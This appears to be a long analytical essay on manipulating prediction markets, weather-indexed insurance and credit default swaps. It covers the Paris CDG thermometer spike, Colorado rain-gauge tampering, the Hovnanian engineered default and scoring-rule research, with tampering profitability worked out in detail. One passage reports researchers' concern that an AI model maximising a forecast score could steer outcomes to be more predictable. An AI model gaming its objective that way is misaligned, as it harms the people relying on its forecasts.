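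Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* reports winnings of $34,000, or about €29,000, for the two days. Euronews reports almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, but this is probably the same money, since the amount is so close to the two-day total.

A faulty sensor could cause a sudden jump, but it wouldn't explain the betting. The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million, each more than twice the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the winning $119 bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France said it based its complaint to the airport police on physical findings at one of its devices as well as on the sensor data. Together,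 these facts are strong evidence that someone interfered with the station, but they don't establish who did it or how.

The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer began as online speculation. Travel Extra attributed the theory to Météo-France in a headline, but the agency mentioned only the physical findings and the data in its statement. CNN (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the exact cause.

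The Paris public prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to France's national cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice still describes the tampering as a possibility. No arrest or charge appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the trader may have had nothing to do with the sensor.

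On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund anyone, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, so traders who had correctly judged the weather lost their money.

### How cheap was it?

Neither case has a published figure for the cost of the tampering, so the table uses deliberately high guesses. These are $10,000 in Colorado for materials, fuel and wages, and $50 in Paris for a portable heat source. The Paris column assumes that the trader arranged the spike, which nobody has proved.

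| | Colorado, 2016–17 | Paris, 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tampering (guess) | $10,000 | $50 |
| Stake needed in advance | none | $119 |
| Payout | about $3 million | $21,517 |
| Payout per dollar spent | about 300 | about 127 |
| Time for which readings had to be wrong | during storms over several months | minutes |

Ignoring penalties, an attempt in Paris would have been worthwhile even with a one in 127 chance of success. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine would cost $10,000 on average, less than half the profit.

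The Colorado figure excludes the farmers' share of the premiums, which would have been at least $150,000 at the rate given earlier, though they could pay it out of the proceeds. It also excludes the blackmail money paid to Fox, an accomplice, which probably exceeded the cost of all the tampering. Counting the $28,000 that Esch certainly paid Fox lowers the return from 300 to about 80 times the outlay.

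The table omits the harm, in both cases, to people who relied on the instrument for other purposes. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the Charles de Gaulle readings to choose runways and set the spacing between aircraft. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who was among those who reported the anomaly, was watching the station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay according to its measurements. A false reading could therefore have triggered an insurance payout as well as a payout on a bet.

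### Protecting the reading

Stark said that the weather service had discussed building a fence to protect the Springfield gauge, but there are hundreds of gauges across the western United States, many in remote places. An airport isn't necessarily secure either. Euronews reports that the Paris sensor stood near the airport's perimeter. Anyone can write a contract on a public thermometer, so the weather service has to pay to guard it while the exchange collects the trading fees.

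Several thermometers would probably have been enough in Paris if Polymarket had used their median reading. Suppose that three stations recorded highs of 18C, 18C and 22C. The average is 19.3C, so a bet against 18C would still win, but the median, or middle value, is 18C, so the bet would lose. To change the median, a cheat would have to heat two thermometers in different places on the same evening. Moving to Le Bourget only replaced one thermometer with another.

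The Colorado index already used several gauges, and the group simply tampered with several. A median would have given less protection there, as the earlier example of a $2,000 policy with an 80% trigger makes clear:

| Gauges blocked, out of four | Average index | Payment | Median index | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| 1 | 75% | $125 | 100% | $0 |
| 2 | 50% | $750 | 50% | $750 |
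| 3 | 25% | $1,375 | 0% | $2,000 |

Using the median reading instead of the average removes all the profit from blocking a single gauge. If a cheat blocks two gauges, he makes the same amount under either method, and if he blocks three, he makes more under the median. The extra gauges in Colorado helped mainly because visiting them all took more people, and one of those people talked about the scheme.

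An exchange can also reduce the influence of any single moment. A daily maximum is especially easy to manipulate, because a single high reading sets it for the day. Polymarket could take the median temperature within each hour and use the highest of the 24 results. Someone would then have to keep the sensor hot for more than half an hour, and other people might notice. Polymarket's later switch to average prices for its Bitcoin contracts used the same idea. A median over time wouldn't work for rain. Most days in a dry county have no rain, so the median day's rainfall is zero whether or not anyone has blocked the gauge.

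An automatic check for implausible readings would easily have caught the Paris spike, because the temperature rose by 5C on a cooling evening and only at one station. Traders and amateur meteorologists on a French weather forum spotted it without any special access. Rainfall is harder to check, because a blocked gauge reads zero, which is a normal value, and thunderstorms can soak one town and miss the next. Discarding every reading that differed from those nearby would throw away some true readings and deny payment to some honest farmers. Comparing the gauges with weather radar would help, since forecasters could see the storms that the gauges were missing.

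Such checks are useful only if someone can delay the payment. In Colorado, technicians found cut wires and silicone months before the group finished collecting. A rule that suspended payments in any square with a damaged gauge could have saved much of the $3 million, but it would also have made honest farmers wait during what might have been a real drought.

Capping payouts works badly in both cases. If Polymarket had limited each account to $500 on a contract, the trader would have needed 43 accounts to make about the same profit. But the French regulator found that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, so one person could have opened all 43. A cap on rainfall insurance can't be much lower than what a farmer might lose in a drought, or the insurance would be of little use. The insurer could instead require proof of damage before making a large payment.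 That would have removed most of the profit from faking a drought in a wet season, but it would have brought back the inspections that index insurance was supposed to avoid.

For temperature bets, closing the market earlier might be more effective than a cap. Suppose trading had stopped in the morning, when traders thought there was a 60% chance that the high would be something other than 18C. A $119 bet against 18C would then have made a profit of $79 instead of $21,398. Someone could still win by heating the sensor, but would need a stake of over $32,000 to make the same profit. A bet that large would be hard to place in such a market and even harder to hide.

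### Contracts that one person can settle

US exchanges already have a legal duty to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a 2026 CFTC advisory reminded exchanges of this duty and of their duty to monitor trading in real time. The duty to list only such contracts evidently leaves exchanges a lot of room for judgement, since it applied in October 2025, when Kalshi listed contracts on the words Armstrong might say on Coinbase's earnings call.

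On 10 June 2026 the CFTC proposed more detailed rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. The proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), sets out how the agency would decide whether a type of contract is against the public interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*, one factor is whether a contract presents particular risks of manipulation, unreliable settlement or leaks by insiders.

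In sport, the proposal would generally allow contracts on final scores, winning margins and total statistics for a player or team. *No injuries, no props* reports that it would probably bar contracts on injuries, refereeing decisions and single actions by a named participant. That would rule out a contract on Emmanuel Clase's next pitch. But it would still allow contracts on winning margins, which the college basketball fixers used, and on a player's total statistics, which Jontay Porter kept low by leaving games early.

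The proposal also treats a contract as more suspect when insight into the event is concentrated "in a single individual". This factor concerns knowledge of the outcome rather than control over it, though the two often go together. Armstrong knew what he would say because he was the one saying it. But millions of people can form a reasonable view of tomorrow's temperature in Paris, so a contract on it looks safe by this test, even though one person standing beside the sensor might be able to decide it. The factor about settlement suits weather contracts better because it directs attention to the instrument.

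Identifying traders would make cheating riskier even where the instrument can still be tampered with. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that the CFTC has adopted a final rule requiring exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting requirements begin on 29 January 2027. But American rules would not have covered the Paris bets, because the trader placed them on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the CFTC does not regulate.

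France has responded by treating the whole site as illegal gambling. On 16 July 2026 the head of the gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block it. The legal ground was that Polymarket's home page advertised unauthorised betting, but the regulator also cited the weather bets and the lack of identity checks. Polymarket had earlier agreed to stop taking money from users in France, but the regulator found that people were getting around that restriction. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that users can also get around the block, and that the company said in August it had gone to court to challenge it.

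Even a perfect block would only partly protect French thermometers. Bettors in other countries could still trade on the temperature in Paris, and any of them could travel there or pay someone nearby to heat the sensor.

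## Hovnanian 2018: a debt default arranged for the insurance payout

In May 2018 the American homebuilder Hovnanian Enterprises missed an interest payment that it owed to its own subsidiary and could easily afford. It had announced four months earlier that it would do so. It had agreed to miss the payment in return for cheap loans from GSO Capital Partners, an investment firm owned by Blackstone. GSO held contracts that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. The missed payment was real, whereas the Colorado farmers collected because rain gauges recorded a drought that had not happened.

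### What a credit default swap pays

A credit default swap is a contract in which the buyer pays the seller a regular premium, and the seller pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults. A bank that has lent money to the borrower can use a swap as insurance. An investor who has lent the borrower nothing can buy the same contract as a bet that the borrower will default, because swaps do not require an insurable interest. The borrower is not a party to the contract and has no say in who buys it.

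Most traders use standard terms written by their trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the trigger in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018), its ruling in the lawsuit over the Hovnanian deal. A North American company had defaulted if at least $1 million remained unpaid after the due date and any grace period had passed. A committee of banks and investment firms decided whether that had happened.

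The seller then pays the difference between the face value of the debt and the price of the borrower's cheapest bond, as set at auction. A swap on $100 of debt pays $60 if that bond sells for 40 cents on the dollar, but only $5 if it sells for 95 cents. This works roughly like indemnity, because a default that does lenders little harm normally leads to a small payment.

GSO had arranged a default before. Matt Levine's Bloomberg View column *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again* describes how GSO refinanced Codere, a Spanish gaming company, on condition that Codere paid some interest a few days late. Codere was in serious trouble, so its bonds fetched only 54.5 cents on the dollar in the auction, and GSO received 45.5 cents per dollar of cover. But almost all of Hovnanian's bonds traded near face value in late 2017, so a default alone would have paid GSO much less.

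### The deal

Hovnanian needed to replace $369 million of debt due in 2019, and its agreements with other lenders stopped it from using its cash to repay most of that debt early. Ryan Mollett, a senior manager at GSO, began planning the deal in February 2017, after another company, iHeart Communications, had deliberately defaulted. Hovnanian announced the terms that December. They are set out in the ruling and in Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint*, filed by a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian:

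1. GSO would lend Hovnanian up to $212.5 million for nine years at 5% interest. According to IFR's *Hovnanian eyes debt swap, shrugs off consent worries*, Solus and Goldman Sachs had offered loans at 8% to 10.75%.
2. GSO and other investors would exchange Hovnanian notes paying 8% for cash and two new bonds. One bond paid 13.5% and matured in 2026, and the other paid 5% and matured in 2040.
3. A Hovnanian subsidiary called Sunrise Trail would buy $26 million of the old 8% notes.
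4. Hovnanian would not pay Sunrise Trail the interest due on those notes on 1 May 2018.

Six months' interest at 8% on $26 million is $1.04 million, just above the $1 million threshold. On $24 million it would have been $960,000, and the swaps would not have paid. The default was also too small to let Hovnanian's other lenders demand their money back. Outside bondholders would still get their interest on time.

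The 5% bond was meant to increase the payout. Few investors would pay full price for a 22-year bond from a risky company at half the interest rate of its other debt, and analysts expected it to trade at about 50 cents on the dollar. The 13.5% bond was worth more than its face value, so the two together were still attractive. Solus calculated that a single bond paying 9.3% would have cost Hovnanian almost the same. The District Court found that the purpose of using two bonds was to maximise GSO's payout.

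### A $1 million default and a $167 million payout

GSO held swaps on $333 million of Hovnanian debt, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), a law firm's account of the deal. The payout depended on the cheapest bond available for the auction:

| Cheapest bond | Price per $100 | Payout on $333 million of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A bond trading near face value | $97 | $10 million |
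| A small existing bond paying 2% | $78 | $73 million |
| The new 5% bond due in 2040 | $50 | $167 million |
| A proposed 3% bond due in 2047 | $30 | $233 million |

Solus said all of Hovnanian's existing debt traded near or above face value, but Levine had found the 2% bond trading at about 78 cents on the dollar in November 2017. Even at that price, the new 5% bond more than doubled the payout.

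Hovnanian proposed the 3% bond in 2018. Levine explains in *Hovnanian's Weird CDS Trade Gets Weirder* (Bloomberg View) that swap sellers had been bidding up the price of the 5% bond to reduce what they would owe, so the company tried to issue a bond worth even less. Too few bondholders accepted the offer.

At a bond price of 50 cents, GSO stood to collect about $160 for every dollar of interest Hovnanian withheld. The missed payment cost the Hovnanian group nothing, since the money stayed within the group. The main cost of the scheme was the discount GSO gave on its loans. Hovnanian borrowed about $200 million at 5%, which was 3 to 5.75 percentage points less than the rival offer and saved it roughly $6 million to $12 million a year. Over nine years, at a discount rate of 10%, those savings had a present value of about $35 million to $67 million. GSO therefore gave Hovnanian between about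 a fifth and two-fifths of the expected payout in return for defaulting.

This estimate is rough because the rival loans had different conditions and the calculation leaves out the exchanged bonds. GSO had also been paying swap premiums, which Solus estimated at tens of millions of dollars a year. Even so, both GSO and Hovnanian could gain substantially from the deal at the swap sellers' expense.

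GSO also owned a large amount of Hovnanian's debt, so requiring an insurable interest would not have kept it from buying swaps. Limiting the payout to GSO's loss from the missed interest payment would have removed the profit, because GSO did not own the notes on which Hovnanian defaulted.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Solus, which had sold swaps on $260.5 million of Hovnanian debt, sued GSO and Hovnanian on 11 January 2018. It alleged market manipulation and misleading disclosures, and asked the court to block the deal. It compared swap sellers to home insurers, who could not price a policy if owners could burn down their houses for the insurance money. Solus also said that rumours of the deal had already driven up the price of swaps, causing it a paper loss of more than $60 million.

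On 29 January, Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to block the deal, reasoning that money would be enough to compensate Solus if it later won the case. She did not decide whether the deal was manipulation. She thought swap traders could protect themselves by changing ISDA's standard contract. A former ISDA chief executive, testifying for Solus, had doubted this, because the committee needed a clear rule and a ban on engineered defaults would require it to judge a company's intentions.

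The committee kept to the existing rules. In April it declined to consider whether it could exclude a bond that would make the auction price artificially low. Four days later, CFTC staff warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults "may constitute market manipulation".

The CFTC's authority to act was unclear. It has no jurisdiction over swaps on a single company, as Mondaq's *CFTC Warns That Manufacturing CDS Events May Constitute Manipulation* notes. But it does oversee swaps on broad indexes, and Hovnanian was one of 100 companies in a widely traded index. Aitan Goelman, the agency's former head of enforcement, thought it could bring a case and compared engineered payouts to match-fixing, according to *CFTC probed CDS market under last enforcement head*. But by December 2019, neither the CFTC nor the other regulators concerned had brought a definitive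 case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regulatory Scrutiny of Manufactured Credit Events* (2019).

Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May 2018. On 30 May Solus settled with GSO and Hovnanian, and Hovnanian paid the overdue interest the same day, in time to stop the swaps from paying out. GSO agreed not to support any future failure to pay by Hovnanian. Hovnanian Enterprises (2018) told investors that it had made no settlement payment, admitted no wrongdoing and kept all the benefits of GSO's financing.

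GSO may still have made money. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Goldman Sachs, another swap seller, had offloaded most of its position earlier in May, a large part of it to GSO. Goldman would normally have had to pay someone to take on that risk when a default looked likely. If it paid GSO, then GSO collected part of its winnings before the event was settled, as George Santos did when he sold his contracts early.

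### Manipulation, or a contract that paid as written?

GSO's defenders could point out that the swaps defined default precisely and that Hovnanian was going to meet that definition. Nobody needed to tamper with a record. Securities filings disclosed the planned default, although K&L Gates note that Hovnanian does not appear to have disclosed GSO's swap position. Better monitoring might have caught the problem with the Paris thermometer, but it would not have helped here, because the committee would have been right to conclude that Hovnanian had missed a payment of more than $1 million.

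In *Engineered Credit Default Swaps* (2019), the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher thinks such deals are probably legal for much the same reason, since they generally involve no fraud or misrepresentation. She still wants to curb them because they harm people outside the deal by making swap prices less informative and damaging trust in the market.

Another defence is that sellers can charge for the risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* (2018) sets out the argument of GSO's expert witness. Only a few companies have the combination of debts and financial trouble needed for an engineered default, and sellers can often identify them from public documents. If a seller thinks there is a 4% chance each year of such a default, which would pay $50 per $100 of cover, it can add $2 to the annual premium. The witness also argued that the market had stayed active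 after the Codere and iHeart defaults.

This shows that sellers can survive some engineered defaults, but charging a higher premium protects them less when the buyer can arrange the default. A seller who estimates a 4% chance of default may be dealing with a buyer who is already negotiating with the company. That buyer would still find the higher premium cheap, while a bank that only wanted insurance would pay more for the same protection.

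Levine called such trades "cute and fun" in 2017 but was less sure about them by 2018. He thought it might be acceptable for a trivial default to trigger a payout that still reflected the price of the company's real debt, or for a real default to trigger a payout unrelated to bondholders' losses. But Hovnanian's deal combined a trivial default with an artificial payout, so the company could more or less decide whether the swaps paid.

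Solus had also offered Hovnanian loans at below-market rates, with a clause that would have penalised the company for triggering the swaps. Both GSO and Solus were therefore using cheap loans to try to influence the outcome of their own bets. GSO offered more, and according to the court record, Hovnanian chose GSO's terms as the best for shareholders. Unlike GSO, Solus wanted Hovnanian to keep paying its debts, as the company had already promised to do.

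### The 2019 contract change

ISDA changed the standard terms in July 2019. Its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* counts a missed payment as a credit event only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the borrower. The committee now has to look at why the company did not pay.

Hovnanian's default would have shown most of the warning signs listed in the accompanying guidance. The company had arranged the default with a swap buyer, had enough cash to pay, and owed the money only to an affiliate. It had also issued a new bond that was likely to be the cheapest in the auction.

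A separate optional rule deals with such bonds. If a bond's issue price is below 95% of its face value, the rule can count the bond at its issue price, then raise that figure in a straight line until the bond matures. Suppose a 22-year bond with a face value of $100 counts as issued at $50. At first, someone who bought a $100 swap would need two of these bonds to settle it. If each trades at $50, the two are worth $100, so the swap buyer makes no profit. For bonds issued in an exchange, the rule divides the value of the old debt among the new bonds according to their terms, so a company can't avoid the rule by declaring that it issued a poor bond at full price.

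The new wording still allows some arranged defaults. If a company is close to bankruptcy, it can agree to miss a payment so that lenders who own swaps collect on them and accept a restructuring. ISDA allowed this deliberately, because those lenders might otherwise prefer a bankruptcy that triggers their swaps. The committee therefore has to decide whether a restructuring is a real rescue or a pretext for a swap payout.

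A secret arrangement might also succeed, because the committee has no duty to investigate and may presume that a missed payment is linked to financial trouble unless it has information to the contrary. ISDA acknowledges that the test may exclude even a missed payment that nobody arranged, if the cause was something other than financial trouble.

The change also applies only to contracts that adopt it, and it covers only failures to pay. Fletcher considered ISDA's proposal too narrow because swap sellers can also influence outcomes by helping a company avoid default, which the change does not prevent. For example, the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management lent money to the newspaper publisher McClatchy in a way that traders believed would benefit those betting that its parent company would keep paying its debts.

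## Paying forecasters who can change the outcome

The swaps on Hovnanian's debt were due to pay out even though the company had planned its default. Economists and computer scientists have looked for payment formulas that reward good forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to interfere with the event. The best-known formula makes interfering with rare events much less profitable than a fair-odds bet does, but it still rewards interference. Other formulas never reward harm, but they are expensive.

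### How to pay for an honest forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. A simple one might pay $70 for a 70% forecast of rain if it rains, and $30 if it stays dry. This rule encourages exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects $58 from saying so but $70 from forecasting 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than his true belief. It is strictly proper if he always expects to earn less by doing so. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If r is the forecast, it pays b ln r when the event happens and b ln(1 − r) when it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the payments. These amounts are never positive, so an organiser would add a fixed fee to attract forecasters. Someone who believes that the chance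 is q expects:

b[q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)]

This is highest when q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which means r = q.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cannot change q. If he can, he has a reason to make the event more predictable, because an honest forecast of a coin toss earns −0.69b on average, while an honest forecast of a certainty earns zero. Other strictly proper rules have a similar flaw. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, sets out the standard result that under any such rule, the expected payment for honesty is a strictly convex function of the probability. Its graph curves upwards, so the forecaster will always prefer some probabilities to others.

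### What a rare event is worth

Robin Hanson turned the logarithmic rule into a market. It has a current price, p, and anyone can change it to a new price, p′. As Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, explain, a trader who does so collects the difference between the two scores. If the event happens, he gains:

b ln p′ − b ln p = b ln(p′/p)

If it doesn't, he gets b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)), which is a loss if he raised the price.

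In practice, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. They buy them from an automated dealer, the logarithmic market maker, which raises its price with each purchase. The parameter b measures the market's depth, or how much money it takes to move the price. With b at $1,000, a trader has to buy about 6,792 contracts to raise the price from 1% to 90%. They cost $2,293, an average of 34 cents each. If the event happens, they pay $6,792, for a profit of about $4,500 ($1,000 × ln 90). The first contract costs about a cent, but the trader can buy very few at that price. A bet at fair 1% odds would pay $100 for every dollar staked.

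Someone who can make the event certain earns the most by pushing the price as close to 100% as he can. His profit is then almost b ln(1/p), where p is the starting price. That is about 4.6b for a 1% event and 0.69b for a 50% event, so he earns less than seven times as much for causing an event that was 50 times less likely.

If his attempt succeeds only with probability q, he should raise the price to q. His expected gain is then:

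b[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in brackets is the relative entropy of q from p, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A trader expects to make nothing without interfering or knowing more than the market, so this whole amount is a reward for interference. It replaces (q − p)R in the basic condition. The table uses the earlier example, a $2,000 attempt that makes the event 90% likely.

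| Base probability | Most a trader can gain by making the event certain | Expected gain from making it 90% likely | Depth b at which a $2,000 attempt breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69b | 0.37b | $5,430 |
| 0.1 | 2.30b | 1.76b | $1,140 |
| 0.01 | 4.61b | 3.82b | $523 |
| 0.001 | 6.91b | 5.89b | $339 |

The break-even depth falls by a factor of about ten when the event's probability drops from 50% to 1%. With fair-odds bets, the break-even stake fell by a factor of 111.

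The operator can protect a market by choosing a small b, but the price then becomes less useful. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that tiny trades cause large price movements when b is too small, while prices barely move and the operator risks a large loss when it is too large. In a market that opens at 50%, that loss can reach b ln 2.

The logarithmic limit also applies only to the market maker's money. If other traders sell until the price falls back to 1%, the person who plans to cause the event can buy again and make up to another 4.6b at their expense. An exchange where traders deal with each other may have no formula that limits the gain, and the winning $119 bet on the temperature in Paris returned about 180 times the stake.

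### Traders who work on the project

Companies including Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo! and Google have used prediction markets internally, for example to forecast sales. Employees who trade in such a market may also be able to influence the result. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) modelled a contract that pays $1 if a project meets its deadline.

The traders in the model start with different opinions about the project, and each has some private information. Each can also help or sabotage the project. Sabotage costs as much as an equal amount of help, and each additional unit of either costs more than the last. The traders' aversion to risk doesn't depend on their wealth, and each ignores the effect of his own trades on the price.

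In equilibrium, optimists bet on the project's success and then help it, while pessimists bet against it and then sabotage it. Much of this work can cancel out, so employees may waste effort working against each other. The price still reflects everyone's information, along with the effects of their interference.

The two sides' efforts rarely cancel out exactly. With two equally risk-averse traders, each one's incentive to interfere is proportional to the gap between his estimate and the price. Suppose the optimist puts the chance of success at 30% and the pessimist at 10%. The price settles at about 18% because the model averages the logarithms of their odds. The optimist is 12 points from the price and the pessimist only 8, so the optimist tries harder and the project becomes more likely to succeed. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist tries harder. Interference therefore pulls the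 probability towards 50%, but never past it, so unlikely events become somewhat more likely.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that sabotage takes as much effort as help. One engineer can often delay a product launch but can rarely ensure that it happens on time. If sabotage is much easier, pessimists could have the advantage even when success is already unlikely. Ottaviani and Sørensen also call their assumption about prices "perhaps unrealistic" and leave it to others to measure how much manipulation happens in real companies.

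### When two traders decide the outcome

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model traders who completely decide the outcome. Their model resembles an experiment in which students traded on the ratings their class would give its instructors.

Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of an instructor, either good or bad. The market opens at 50%. Alice trades first, and then Bob may get a chance to trade. After that they both vote, and the contract pays $1 if both vote "good", 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote "bad". There is no penalty for voting dishonestly. Alice votes for whatever earns her the most money, and so does Bob if he has traded. If he hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

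If Alice raises the price, a "good" vote earns her more whatever Bob does, so Bob knows how she will vote. He can vote "good" too and push the price to 100%. Or he can vote "bad", which makes the contract worth 50 cents, and push the price back to 50%. If Alice has set the price at x, the logarithmic rule pays him:

- b ln(1/x) for agreeing with her
- b ln(1/2) − (b/2)[ln x + ln(1 − x)] for disagreeing

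The two are equal when x is 0.8. Above that price Bob would do better to vote against Alice, so she stops at 80%, and in equilibrium he votes with her. She makes 0.47b and he makes 0.22b. Together they make 0.69b, the most that the market maker can lose, without having to talk to each other. Their votes need not reflect what either of them thinks of the instructor.

Alice could instead forecast Bob's honest vote and set the price equal to the average vote she expects. She does this only when Bob is very unlikely to trade. If there is a 52% chance that Bob shares her opinion, she chooses the collusive price unless the chance that he stays out of the market is at least 83%. If there is an 82% chance that he shares it, the threshold is 96%. Even a small chance that Bob will trade can therefore make the price uninformative. If he then doesn't trade, the market closes at 80% or 20%, which reveals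 only how Alice thought he would probably vote.

Having two people control the whole outcome is close to the worst case. Chakraborty and Das expect the incentives to manipulate to be weak when each person has only a small effect. They also assume that changing a vote is free. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) drop that assumption in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*. In their model, Alice and Bob work on a project, and working hard may cost them either more or less than idling. If the difference is within a suitable range, they forecast truthfully and work exactly as hard as they would have without the market, which fits the basic condition.

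### Payments that never reward harm

The organisation paying for the forecasts may not know what interference would cost. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for rules that are safe whatever that cost is. They were concerned that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's market on a product release might encourage sabotage. They worked out which proper scoring rules are "principal-aligned", meaning they never reward a forecaster for harming the principal (the person or organisation paying for the forecast).

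When there is one harmful event, such a rule must never pay more if the event happens than if it doesn't, whatever the forecast was. The quadratic rule, which pays $1 minus the square of the forecast error, doesn't meet this requirement. Someone who forecasts a 90% chance of an attack gets $0.99 if it happens and $0.19 if it doesn't. The organiser can fix this by paying every forecaster an extra $1 if there is no attack. The same person then gets $0.99 after an attack and $1.19 otherwise. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasters can still expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, and $1 is enough to remove the incentive to attack at any forecast.

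No fixed bonus can repair the logarithmic rule in this way, because the gap between its two payments grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. An organiser who refused forecasts above 99% would need a bonus of about 4.6b.

Such bonuses are expensive, especially for rare events. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the organiser pays the bonus 99% of the time, mostly to people who would never have attacked anyone. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs roughly n times as much as one without this protection.

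In an ordinary market based on a scoring rule, each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the operator's total payment depends only on the first and last prices. But if any one of 100 employees could sabotage a product launch, each of them needs a separate incentive not to, which means paying 100 bonuses. Shi and colleagues found a similar cost when they allowed for uncertainty about what the principal wants and for limits on what forecasters can do.

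Preventing bad incentives can also mean learning less. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action to a firm and predicts the result. If the firm pays for accuracy, he may recommend something bad but predictable. In one example, an action that is certain to end badly earns a score of 1, while the best action, which could end in any of four equally likely ways, would earn 0.25. They found that the rules without this problem amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, without letting him bet against it. The firm can then learn the expected value of the recommended action, but it can't reward him for revealing how risky that action is without also distorting his recommendation.

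### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Sometimes the forecast alone changes the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which might lead people to buy goods before their money loses value and so cause the inflation.

Suppose a published forecast of 10% leaves the chance of high inflation at 10%, while a forecast of 99% causes enough buying to raise it to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate. Under the logarithmic rule, the first earns −0.33b on average and the second earns −0.06b, so the forecaster earns more on average by making high inflation more likely. The 2022 paper shows that strictly proper rules in general fail to deter this kind of manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that deters it in a model that includes audits.

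Researchers have raised the same problem for AI models, since a model that maximises a proper score could favour forecasts that make the world more predictable. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one can gain only if another loses. If one of them steers a decision-maker towards a more predictable action, its rivals find forecasting easier too, so it gains no advantage.

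### How deep is too deep?

Lsusr's essay considers bets on whether its author would publish a blog post. Lsusr argues that if someone would change a market's outcome for $500, the market can be trusted only while its liquidity is below $500.

With a logarithmic market maker, the threshold also depends on the odds. Someone who can make an event certain by spending $500 will profit from doing so if b is above $721 when the market price implies a 50% chance, but b only has to be above $109 when the price implies a 1% chance. A value of b low enough to remove the incentive to cause a 50% event may therefore still be too high for an unlikely one.

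Influencing an outcome can also cost much less than it appears to. In the median five-minute Bitcoin window that Dai and colleagues studied, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Although the Bitcoin market was much larger, a manipulator needed to move its price only for a moment and, when the contract was close to even, only slightly. The jump in late trading was 3.9 times as large in near-even windows as in the rest. Weekends, when it takes less money to move the price, accounted for 44% of windows with unusually large bursts of late trading, compared with 27% of normal windows.

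Lengthening the contract seemed to help. Trading rose by only about 7% just before Polymarket's 15-minute contracts settled, compared with about 50% for the five-minute ones. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price over 15 minutes, so a last-second push is less likely to change the result.

One commenter on Lsusr's essay argued that other traders would solve the problem. If they expect someone to cause an event, they will buy contracts on it until the price is high, and that price will be a correct forecast. Another commenter replied with an example. Suppose a contract pays $100 if Lsusr publishes a post, and Lsusr buys one for $1. Other traders guess the plan and bid the price up to $99. Lsusr can now write the post and make $99, or sell the contract and make $98 without writing anything. Few people would write a post for an extra dollar, so the post may never appear,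 and the $99 price would then be a wrong forecast. The first commenter conceded that prediction markets don't work where someone has actual control over the outcome.

The same thing can happen with a logarithmic market maker. Suppose b is $100 and Lsusr buys until the price rises from 1% to 50%. Others then push it to 99%. If Lsusr now sells every contract, the price returns to 50% and the profit is $323 whether or not the post appears. Keeping the contracts and publishing would make $391, so writing the post is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than the $68 difference.

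The reply assumes that other traders will pay $99 to someone who can walk away. If they understood the trick, they would offer less, but then the price would no longer be the confident and correct forecast that the first commenter expected. George Santos sold after his posts had moved the price, which suggests that some people do fall for the trick. If the event is harmful, this is somewhat reassuring, because a would-be saboteur may take the profit without causing the event.

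### The assassination-market objection

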